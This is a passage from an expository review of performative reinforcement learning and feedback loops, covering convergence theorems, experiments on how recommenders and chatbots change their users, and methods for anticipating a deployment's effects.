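V(π_PS, π_PS) ≥ V(π, π_PS) for every π.

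These are the supervised definitions, with environments in place of data distributions and reward in place of loss.

In principle, designers could turn this back into an ordinary decision process by expanding the state to include everything that responds to the agent. The car's actions would then influence pedestrians' expectations as part of the state. But the designers would need to observe those expectations and know how they form, and pedestrians respond to how the car usually behaves, so any single manoeuvre is only a small sample of what they respond to. The performative version includes only the result of the response, without explaining how it arises.

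Mandal and colleagues show that stable and optimal policies can differ even with one state and two actions. To give their example a story, suppose a tutoring app either explains a topic, with probability θ, or sets a quiz. The more often it explains, the more pupils learn from a quiz and the less they learn from yet another explanation. An explanation earns ½ − εθ and a quiz earns ½ + εθ, so the average reward per step is

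θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ).

With ε = 0.2, the best policy is to explain a quarter of the time, which earns 0.525. In the data this policy produces, however, quizzes earn 0.55 and explanations 0.45. A developer who retrains on these data drops the explanations, expects 0.55 and gets 0.5. Explanations and quizzes then earn the same, so the new data give the developer no reason to bring explanations back, and always setting a quiz is the only stable policy.

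Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds gradually and the objective includes a large enough penalty. They work with occupancy measures d instead of policies, because this makes the return a linear function. They assume that changing d by some distance changes the rewards by at most ε_r times that distance and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. At each round the developer maximizes the reward minus (λ/2)‖d‖², a penalty that favours spreading visits evenly. The supervised proof doesn't carry over directly, because a change in the transition rules also changes which occupancy measures are possible. With S states, retraining converges if

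λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

This condition is very demanding. With ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a weak response (ε_r = ε_p = 0.01), λ must be about 2 million. If no step earns more than 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 4.9 million for any policy. The guarantee therefore covers a policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible and gives the reward almost no weight. The theorem offers little reassurance for a realistic system, though retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty. Mandal and colleagues explored how the penalty affects convergence in a simulated grid with a second agent that responds to the first.

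### Searching for the optimal policy

Retraining leads away from the tutoring app's best policy. A developer could find that policy by deploying slightly different policies and comparing their results, because each policy's score would then include its own effect on the pupils. If the app explains 10 percent of the time for one term and 20 percent the next, its average reward rises from 0.516 to 0.524, which suggests explaining more.

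Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithm that provably gets close to an optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the desired precision. In each round, the algorithm takes small steps forwards and backwards from the current policy along random directions, and measures the return of each altered policy in the environment that policy produces. It uses the differences in return to estimate how return changes with the policy. It then moves part of the way towards the policy that looks best by that estimate, while keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

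The guarantee requires the rewards and transition rules to change smoothly with the policy, and every policy to visit every state reasonably often. The objective must also include a bonus for randomness that is strong compared with the environment's response. The algorithm therefore finds an optimum of the reward plus the bonus, which may not be the optimum of the reward alone. If the bonus is too weak, the algorithm still finds a policy that no small change improves, but that policy can be further from the optimum the more strongly the environment responds.

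The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations to come within ε of the optimum. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, that is 10,000 evaluations for ε = 0.1 and 100 million for ε = 0.01. Chen and Huang found that their method beat retraining in a simulation, where evaluations are easy to run. For a real tutoring app, each evaluation would mean releasing a different version and waiting for pupils to adapt to it.

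### Local and global stability

The convergence results for both stable and optimal policies assume that the environment responds gradually, which is hard to verify and often false when other agents respond strategically. In supervised learning, an institution can avoid this assumption by drawing a model at random from a suitable mixture. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that mixtures of policies give a weaker guarantee in reinforcement learning.

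A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies produced. Local stability also compares the mixture with other choices of action in those environments, but it weights each state by how often the deployed policies visited it, even though an alternative policy might visit quite different states. For a single policy, local stability means that no small adjustment would improve its return in the environment it produced.

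Mandal separates the two with an example, retold here as a story about a courier. The courier must pass two junctions, going left or right at each. An opponent who knows the courier's policy blocks either all the left roads or all the right roads, whichever hurts that policy more. Suppose the courier mixes two policies that are almost coin flips, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right. The opponent blocks the left roads for the first and the right roads for the second, so the courier gets through about a quarter of the time.

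Changing the choice at one junction doesn't help. A courier that always goes left at the first junction and flips a coin at the second gets through half the time when the right roads are blocked and never when the left roads are, so its average success rate is still a quarter. The mixture is therefore locally stable, to within an arbitrarily small gap. But a courier that goes left at both junctions always gets through when the right roads are blocked, so it would succeed half the time across the same two environments. The mixture therefore isn't globally stable, and Mandal proved that no other mixture is either.

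The courier still shouldn't always go left, because the opponent would then block the left roads and the courier would never arrive. Against an opponent who responds this way, no policy gets through more than a quarter of the time, so flipping a coin at each junction is performatively optimal. Global stability compares coin-flipping with alternatives without accounting for how the opponent would respond to them, so failing that test isn't necessarily a fault.

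Local stability is always attainable. Mandal gives an algorithm that, after each deployment, shifts probability in every state towards the actions that earned more, with larger shifts in states the policy visited more often. An equal mixture of all the policies it deploys approaches local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. The same holds for several agents that learn independently. With ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, about 35,000 deployments are enough to guarantee a gap from local stability of at most 1, where the highest possible return is 10.

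Global stability requires a limit on how much the transition rules can change. Let ε_P be the most that any deployment can move the probabilities of the next state away from some fixed reference, added up over all next states. A similar algorithm then reaches a gap of γε_P/(1 − γ)³ plus a term that vanishes as the rounds accumulate. The rewards can jump by any amount, and so can the transition rules within that limit. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the remaining gap is 9 out of a possible 10, so even a one percent change in where actions lead makes the guarantee almost useless. A sharper analysis might reduce that figure, but not to zero in general. In a version of the courier's problem with only two junctions, every mixture has a gap of at least order γ²ε_P²/(1 − γ), no matter how much data the algorithm collects.

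## What do experiments show about recommenders and chatbots changing their users?

The convergence theorems assume a response to each model. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly people respond to real products, and recommenders have been tested the most.

A recommender and its users form a feedback loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The platform's software scores candidate videos for each user based on a profile of the user's past behaviour, the features of the video and circumstances such as the time of day. The app then shows the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos, and the user watches some and swipes past the rest. The platform retrains the recommender on these reactions, and the updated version chooses what to show next. An average user goes through about 400 videos a day and watches 120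 of them for at least five seconds, so the platform collects a lot of new data daily.

This loop can change what people see, what the platform records about them, and what they want. Suppose a viewer finishes 30 percent of the cooking clips they are shown and 50 percent of the football clips. If the feed shows 80 cooking clips and 20 football clips, the viewer finishes 24 and 10 of them, so cooking makes up 71 percent of the finished clips. If the feed shows 20 cooking clips and 80 football clips, the viewer finishes 6 and 40, and cooking makes up 13 percent. What the viewer sees and what the platform records differ greatly between the two feeds, but the viewer's tastes are the same.

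Preferences have changed only if the viewer would now react differently to the same clips, for example by finishing 20 percent of the cooking clips after a month of football. An operator who looks only at cooking's share of finished clips can't tell a change in preferences from a change in which clips were shown. The percentage of cooking clips the viewer finishes is a better guide, but it also rises when the recommender gets better at choosing among cooking clips.

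### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. X let people choose between a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow with the newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts, hides some and adds posts from other accounts. The researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Because 24 percent of participants were already using the chronological feed before the experiment, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

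The table gives the change in percentage points compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
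| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Zelensky question, for example, runs from 1.8 to 13 points. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The shift in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

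To find out how the feed might have changed people's views, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under both settings. News organizations wrote 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11 percent in the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had a larger share of posts from political activists (27 percent, compared with 22 percent) and of conservative posts (17 percent, compared with 15 percent). People who switched to the algorithmic feed were also more likely to start following conservative activists.

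When a user follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of participants whom the researchers had moved to the algorithm would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological setting. This estimate comes from a small subsample, but it suggests that switching the algorithm off would not restore the old feed.

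A test that only switches a system off can therefore miss a lasting effect. Suppose an algorithm leads 10 of every 100 users to follow an account that changes their views. If researchers switch the algorithm on for 100 people who have never used it, they will find 10 changed people, compared with none in a comparison group of the same size. If they instead start with people who have used it for years, both groups already contain 10 changed people. Switching it off for one group leaves 10 in each, so the estimated effect is zero.

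The second test shows what would happen if the operator switched the algorithm off today. It doesn't show whether the algorithm changed people in the first place unless such changes fade once the algorithm is off.

Differences between the groups could also explain the results. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but the groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much people like to control what they see. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence that the attitudes would last is indirect.

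The algorithm would have looked good by X's own measures, because engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched it on. Under an objective based on engagement, that would be an improvement regardless of any change in their politics.

### Experiments that found little or no political effect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, this substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm off had the same result. The Meta study is good evidence that a chronological feed would not have quickly changed users' politics, but it can't show whether the algorithm had influenced them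 in earlier years. The X results don't settle that either, because Meta's algorithm may have promoted different content and never had a political effect.

Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating people's Facebook accounts reduced political polarization. This result fits their explanation, because deactivation also removes posts from accounts that people already follow.

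In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that slanted video recommendations had no detectable short-term polarizing effect on people's attitudes. They were testing the common worry that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards ever more extreme videos. They ran four experiments on two political issues with nearly 9,000 people, using a website that imitated YouTube and offered real videos, and varied whether the recommendations were balanced or slanted.

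These experiments introduced slanted recommendations, so they avoid the weakness of the Meta study. But the project used about 130,000 manipulated recommendations, or roughly 14 per participant, which is very little exposure compared with years of daily viewing. Liu, Hu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. If 1 percent of viewers moved by 20 points on an attitude scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.2 points, and an experiment of this size would probably miss it.

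Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked instead what people would have watched if they had simply followed the recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that user's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then continued with the videos the user had watched next, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

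The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the real users had. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage. The data come from after YouTube substantially changed its recommender in 2019, so the results don't show how the earlier version behaved.

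Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between the accounts to users' own preferences. That reasonably describes what people chose at the time, but the method can't detect whether recommendations change anyone's mind, because bots have no opinions. Some of the real users may also have acquired their taste for partisan videos through earlier recommendations, and the researchers would still count that taste as the users' own. The study measures only how the recommender changes exposure for a person with given preferences.

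### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Luo and colleagues studied an experiment in which retraining seems to have made an intervention work against its purpose. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. It stopped boosting the clips for each user once one had appeared in that user's feed.

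The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18 percent higher. The effect on late-night use then declined but was still 3.6 percent in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks.

Luo and colleagues call their proposed mechanism forced exploration. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos, so it showed them few and collected little data that could correct the mistake. The warehouse robot that never tries a conveyor belt because its reward model underrates the belt has the same problem. Users' reactions to the boosted clip gave the platform data it would not otherwise have recorded. Retraining on that data changed the feed in a way that kept people watching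 after the boost had ended.

The changes in the feed give this account some support. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9 percent relative to the comparison group, and the share about anime rose by 2.5 percent. The share about books fell by 2.4 percent, and the share about cars by 1.8 percent. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which doesn't depend on the short-video recommender, did not change.

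The clips might instead have worked as advertisements for celebrity entertainment. In that case, users should have become more willing to watch whatever celebrity-related videos the feed offered. To check this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play.

Users played a larger share of the videos in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relation to how closely the category was linked to celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. They can't fully rule out that the clips made people like the platform more in general.

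Other details fit the mechanism less well. The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6 percent after the campaign, far less than that of games. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may get a different mix of videos for that reason alone. And the effects are unusually large for such a small change to the feed, as Luo and colleagues themselves say. Only 18 percent of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the reminders account for the whole difference between the groups, they increased late-night use by 93 percent among people who saw one because of the boost.

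If their explanation is right, the campaign changed users' viewing but not necessarily what they wanted. It gave the recommender better data about their existing tastes, which the recommender used to increase engagement, its objective. It is less clear whether users were worse off, because the study did not measure their sleep or wellbeing.

The experiment may have underestimated the true effect on the platform. The recommender pools data from all its users, so reactions from the boosted group could have changed what the comparison group saw and made the two groups look more alike. In general, experiments that randomize users on a shared system can't detect a change that the feedback loop brings to everyone at once.

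### Popular titles and narrower tastes

Recommenders learn most about popular items, because these attract the most clicks. If a recommender then promotes them further, consumption could become concentrated on a few hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) found that recent improvements to Netflix's recommender instead made viewing less concentrated. In an experiment with more than 8.5 million people in early 2025, Netflix withheld all new changes to its recommender from one group of subscribers for 60 days, while another group got each update on release.

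The study measures concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of all titles' shares. If four titles each have a quarter of the plays, the index is 0.25. If one has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 0.52. With the updated recommender, the index fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and by 1.2 percent for plays. Recommendations and plays both shifted away from the most popular 5 percent of titles, mainly towards moderately popular ones. The less popular half of the catalogue gained very little.

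Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data to predict who would like a less popular title. A better recommender needs less data to match these titles to viewers. It can still do little to match the most obscure titles, which have few potential viewers and produce hardly any data.

Subscribers in the updated group watched 0.37 percent more hours and played 1.2 percent more distinct titles. On average, the titles they played suited them about as well as before, judging by viewing time and ratings. All the researchers worked for Netflix, which has an interest in the result but also had the only data that could answer the question.

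The experiment compares two versions of a recommender, so it doesn't show what people would watch without one. It also doesn't show whether their tastes changed, since the updated group may have watched more moderately popular titles only because those titles were easier to find.

Experiments rarely last long enough to follow many rounds of retraining, so researchers also simulate the feedback loop between recommenders and users. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), simulated users choose an item from the recommender's list with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves. After each period, the recommender retrains on their choices. The researchers started the simulation from real records of Amazon purchases and music listening, and tested several recommenders.

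In a simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, when users' reliance on recommendations was held fixed, each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested. Yet at the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption than those who relied on them less, so someone who looked only at that comparison might wrongly conclude that recommendations broaden people's tastes.

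This result depends on how the simulated users choose on their own. Of the items they consider, 40 percent are generally popular, 40 percent come from their own past choices and 20 percent are new to them. A formula then sets the chance of picking each one. People who mostly reconsider familiar items may settle into a narrow range even with little influence from a recommender. The simulation traces the effects of such habits over many rounds, but it doesn't test whether real users have them. The result is also compatible with the Netflix experiment, because an upgrade can spread total viewing across more titles while repeated retraining narrows what each person watches.

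### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other skilled persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the humans chose the topic, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In a separate test, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

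Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human typing speed and message length. *Just the Facts* (2026) also suggests this. An AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and its effect dropped sharply when researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. None of the other changes they tried made a clear difference.

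*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o about a political issue remained a month later.

In all these studies, researchers arranged a conversation whose purpose was to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

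Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Even if the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the GPT-4o study, about 8 points would remain after a month. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

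The covert chatbot may have had a smaller effect mainly because it had to wait for the subject to come up, and so had fewer chances to make its case. If so, the small effect may not carry over to subjects that people discuss with chatbots every day, such as their health or relationships. Secrecy is probably not the main reason for the difference, because in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

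Chatbots may influence political views even less when they aren't told to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a large effect when researchers told a model to argue for one side, but no detectable effect when it discussed the issue without being told to do so. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that although AI persuades people in studies, there is no evidence that it does so on a large scale outside them.

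These experiments measure how conversations affect people's opinions, which is only part of the feedback loop. To study the rest, researchers would have to retrain a chatbot on the reactions of people it had already influenced and see whether the next version influenced them further. They would also need to measure what kind of answers people prefer, because someone who has come to like flattery may hold the same political views as before, and a survey about economic policy would miss the change.

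## How can anyone find out what a deployment will change before it happens?

The experiments on X and Netflix measured systems that were already running. A developer who wants the performatively optimal model, or a hospital that wants the treatment rule under which the most patients survive, has to compare options that nobody has tried. This requires knowing the distribution map D(θ) for new models, but past data show it only for models already deployed. Finding a stable solution requires less information, since Farina and Perdomo's method can reach a stable mixture in relatively few deployments without learning the map.

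### Separating a forecast's effect from its inputs

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when a developer can work out a new model's effects from old records. They consider cases where a forecast changes a person's outcome but not the person's features, as when a bank's forecast of default determines the interest rate. For features x and forecast ŷ, the developer wants to know

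M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

This is the average outcome for people with features x if the bank gave them the forecast ŷ. The "do" means the bank sets the forecast itself, instead of looking up people who happened to receive it. A developer who knows M can use it to calculate the average outcomes a new model's forecasts would produce.

The difficulty is that a model normally gives the same forecast to everyone with the same features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x measures an applicant's debts on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the true chance of default is 0.2x + 0.5ŷ. If the bank's model forecasts 0.4x, applicants default with probability 0.2x + 0.2x = 0.4x, exactly as forecast. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen if the bank halved its forecasts. For the applicants with the most debt (x = 1), they imply:

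| Explanation | Defaults at the current forecast of 40% | Defaults if the forecast were 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Only debts matter: 0.4x | 40% | 40% |
| Both matter: 0.2x + 0.5ŷ | 40% | 30% |
| Only the forecast matters: ŷ | 40% | 20% |

More records of the same kind won't help, because every applicant with x = 1 got the same forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, data from a model with fixed forecasts cannot identify M. A developer who fits defaults to debts alone has in effect chosen the first row.

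The bank could find the right row by randomly raising or lowering each forecast by 10 percentage points. Applicants with x = 1 would then default 35 percent of the time after a forecast of 30 percent, and 45 percent of the time after a forecast of 50 percent. Because the bank chose between the two forecasts at random, the forecast must cause the difference in default rates, which is half a percentage point per point of forecast. This tests only forecasts of 30 and 50 percent, so to predict the effect of a 20 percent forecast, the bank would have to assume that the same straight line continues.

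For a lender, randomizing forecasts would mean charging people random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say lending regulations currently rule out. Some systems already add random noise to their outputs to protect privacy, so their records would already contain the necessary variation. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method that deliberately misclassifies some cases to detect self-caused shift, and they warn that this may be unethical in practice.

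If a model has only a few possible outputs, researchers can also measure its effect by comparing people just above and below a cutoff. Suppose the bank labels applicants high-risk if x is above 0.5, and the chance of default is 0.2x plus 0.1 for anyone with the label. Applicants at 0.49 default 9.8 percent of the time and those at 0.51 default 20.2 percent of the time. The difference in their debts explains only 0.4 percentage points of the gap, so the label explains the other 10. The study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings made the same kind of comparison between pupils. Applying the result away from the cutoff assumes the label affects everyone equally, which is doubtful if, say, a higher interest rate hurts poorer borrowers more.

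The remaining condition is that the model is over-parameterized, which here means that its formula is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. If the bank forecasts 0.4x² instead of 0.4x, applicants with x = 0.5 get a forecast of 10 percent and default 15 percent of the time, while those with x = 1 get a forecast of 40 percent and default 40 percent of the time. Only one formula of the form ax + bŷ fits both groups, and it is the true one, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. But the bank has to know that the direct effect of debts on default is linear. If it allows for a curve, then 0.2x + 0.2x², in which the forecast has no effect, fits just as well. This condition therefore depends more than the other two on an assumption that the bank can't check from its records.

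Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census records with simulated effects of predictions added. They trained a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the first model's prediction. When any of the three conditions held and a new model replaced the first, the second model predicted outcomes about as well as a model trained on data collected under the replacement. When none held, including the first model's prediction increased the errors. The method also requires a record of the old predictions, which few datasets include. It doesn't cover applicants who change their features, or people whose outcomes depend on the predictions made about others.

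### How far a firm can move its users

A firm with little influence may not need the map at all. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure influence by how much a firm could change its users' data by changing its algorithm. Let z(u) be the data on user u under the current algorithm and z_f(u) the data if the firm switched to f. Performative power is

P = the maximum over f of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

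where f ranges over the algorithms the firm could deploy and "dist" is a chosen measure of distance. If one available change would move half of a platform's viewers by ten minutes a day and leave the others alone, P is at least five minutes. Any single change gives a lower bound of this kind, and the investigator doesn't need to know how the algorithm works or what it maximizes.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a model fitted to past data has a performative risk, meaning its expected loss on the data that follow its deployment, at most 4LP above the optimum. Here L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data, and P is performative power, the most that any available model could change the data on average. Suppose no available model could change more than 1 percent of yes-or-no outcomes, and changing one outcome alters the loss by at most 1. The fitted model is then within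 0.04 of the optimum, so the firm has little to gain from steering outcomes. The guarantee covers only the loss, so a firm with little power by this measure can still do great harm, for example if the 1 percent are patients who die.

In a model of strategic classification, a firm's power over its users depends on what else they can choose. People will accept effort or expense to satisfy a firm's classifier only up to the value its service adds over the best alternative, so a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor decisions to each person. Competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce their power to zero. In a different setting, where many firms have the same loss function and share users equally, the market approaches a stable model. If those firms colluded, they would regain a monopoly's power and could choose the optimal model instead.

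Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power for online search in *An engine not a camera: Measuring performative power of online search*. The study followed an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for moving rival price-comparison services down Google's search results while displaying Google's own in prominent boxes.

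The researchers built a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange search results before the page appeared. For each search, it randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes, sometimes along with a swap. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, and the researchers analyzed 45,625 of them.

Google's top result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one place. It lost more than half its clicks when moved down two places. The researchers also measured the combined effect of a lower position and competing displays, using searches where Google normally showed a shopping box (3.2 percent of the data). The top result received 66 percent fewer clicks in second place on a page with advertisements and boxes than in first place on a page without them.

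Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so each tested ranking was close to performatively stable. If a search engine judged its ranking by clicks, the clicks would confirm almost any order of the top three results. Google's order still contained information, because its first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally. Only about 600 searches were on Bing, so the results for Bing are very uncertain. The researchers also assumed that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how a person behaves in the next. They kept their changes small partly for this reason, since a Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had ended after a week when users reacted to the worse results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that such an estimate is a lower bound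 on a platform's power only if what one user sees doesn't affect another. Because clicks are an immediate response, the experiment can't show whether people's opinions changed, or whether websites would rewrite their pages to suit a new ranking.

### Learning from people the model has changed

Developers often try a model on a sample of people before releasing it to the whole population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the results carry over when both the sample and the population respond to the model. It proves generalization bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample.

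In ordinary learning theory, such a bound shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Here it also has a term that depends on m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the model. A larger sample doesn't remove this term unless that share also falls towards zero. If responses are strong enough, the term grows exponentially with the number of times the developer retrains on the changed sample.

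The worst case is that people in the sample behave as the model predicts but the wider population does the opposite. Suppose a company tries a route-planning app in San Francisco, where drivers trust it and behave as it predicts. It then releases the app across the Bay Area, where drivers distrust it and act against its predictions. The trial would make the app look accurate because the company checked it only in San Francisco.

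Rodemann and colleagues apply the bounds to German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their records within 14 days. If those changes were responses to a model that assigns job training, the model's average loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30, with 95 percent confidence. The response accounts for 0.29 of this and ordinary sampling error for 0.01, although only 3 percent of people had a change in their records. The guarantee is loose, since forecasting 50 percent for everyone gives a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. The records don't include any predictions, and Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

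They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In a simulation with 41,585 job seekers, they assigned between 1 and 50 percent to training that always worked. The guarantee for the agency's forecasts weakened as it helped more people. An employment agency should not withhold useful training to keep its forecasts accurate. The trade-off also concerns the guarantees a developer can make while knowing almost nothing about how people respond. An agency that assigned some training places at random would change people's lives just as much, but would learn what the training does.

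Rodemann and colleagues recommend releasing the model fitted to the original sample, because retraining on changed samples weakens the guarantee. The changed samples can still help estimate what share of the population will respond. That estimate assumes the sample represents the population, and a sample from one city may not.

### Rating a system before release

Where nobody can run an experiment, judgement has to do. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating each system as low, medium or high on two scales. Strength is how much deployment changes the data on which the model later trains or is tested, and impact is how serious the consequences of that influence are. A hurricane forecast saves lives but rates low on both, because it doesn't alter the storm. Their examples are:

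| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershocks | Shop stock forecasts | One-time exploitation of a market |
| Medium strength | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Bail risk scores |
| High strength | Characters in a video game | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scores |

They suggest ordinary monitoring where feedback is weak and impact is low or medium, and automated methods such as retraining where feedback is strong but its consequences are contained. Anything with high impact needs human governance, however weak its feedback. In the market example, a model used once produces no data for retraining, so a monitor that looks for a feedback loop would detect nothing, yet the trade may permanently change the market's rules.

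The ratings are subjective, as Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge, and making them requires some idea of how people will respond. A bedtime reminder on a video app would probably have rated low on both scales before the experiment showed that it increased late-night viewing. The matrix is more useful for deciding how much testing a system needs than for replacing the tests.

### What a staged release can miss

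In a staged release, a developer deploys a system to a small group, measures the effects, and expands if they look acceptable. Large platforms already run experiments routinely, though *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that they rarely let academics use their experimental facilities. The developer can also keep a hold-out set, a group whose treatment the model never influences, to show what would have happened without the model. Fybish and Susnjak point out that this raises an ethical problem in medicine, because people in the hold-out set may miss care that would have helped them.

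A short trial will understate slow effects. If users' behaviour moves 10 percent of the remaining way to its eventual state each week, a four-week trial will show only 34 percent of the full change. Feedback from retraining may take even longer to appear. If the new model retrains on data pooled from all users and only 1 percent of them are in the trial, nearly all of its data come from people it hasn't affected. This feedback reaches full strength only after the general release, when there may be no comparison group left.

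Some effects of a deployment appear only when many people use the system. Suppose a back road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars that an app sends there, and the main road takes 30. A trial on 1 percent of 5,000 drivers sends 50 cars down the back road, and they arrive in 20.5 minutes. If the app gave all 5,000 the same advice, the trip would take 70 minutes. A larger random sample of drivers would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure the effect of a partial release rather than a full one. Releasing the app to every driver in some towns and not in others would reveal the congestion, but the company would have only a handful of towns to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

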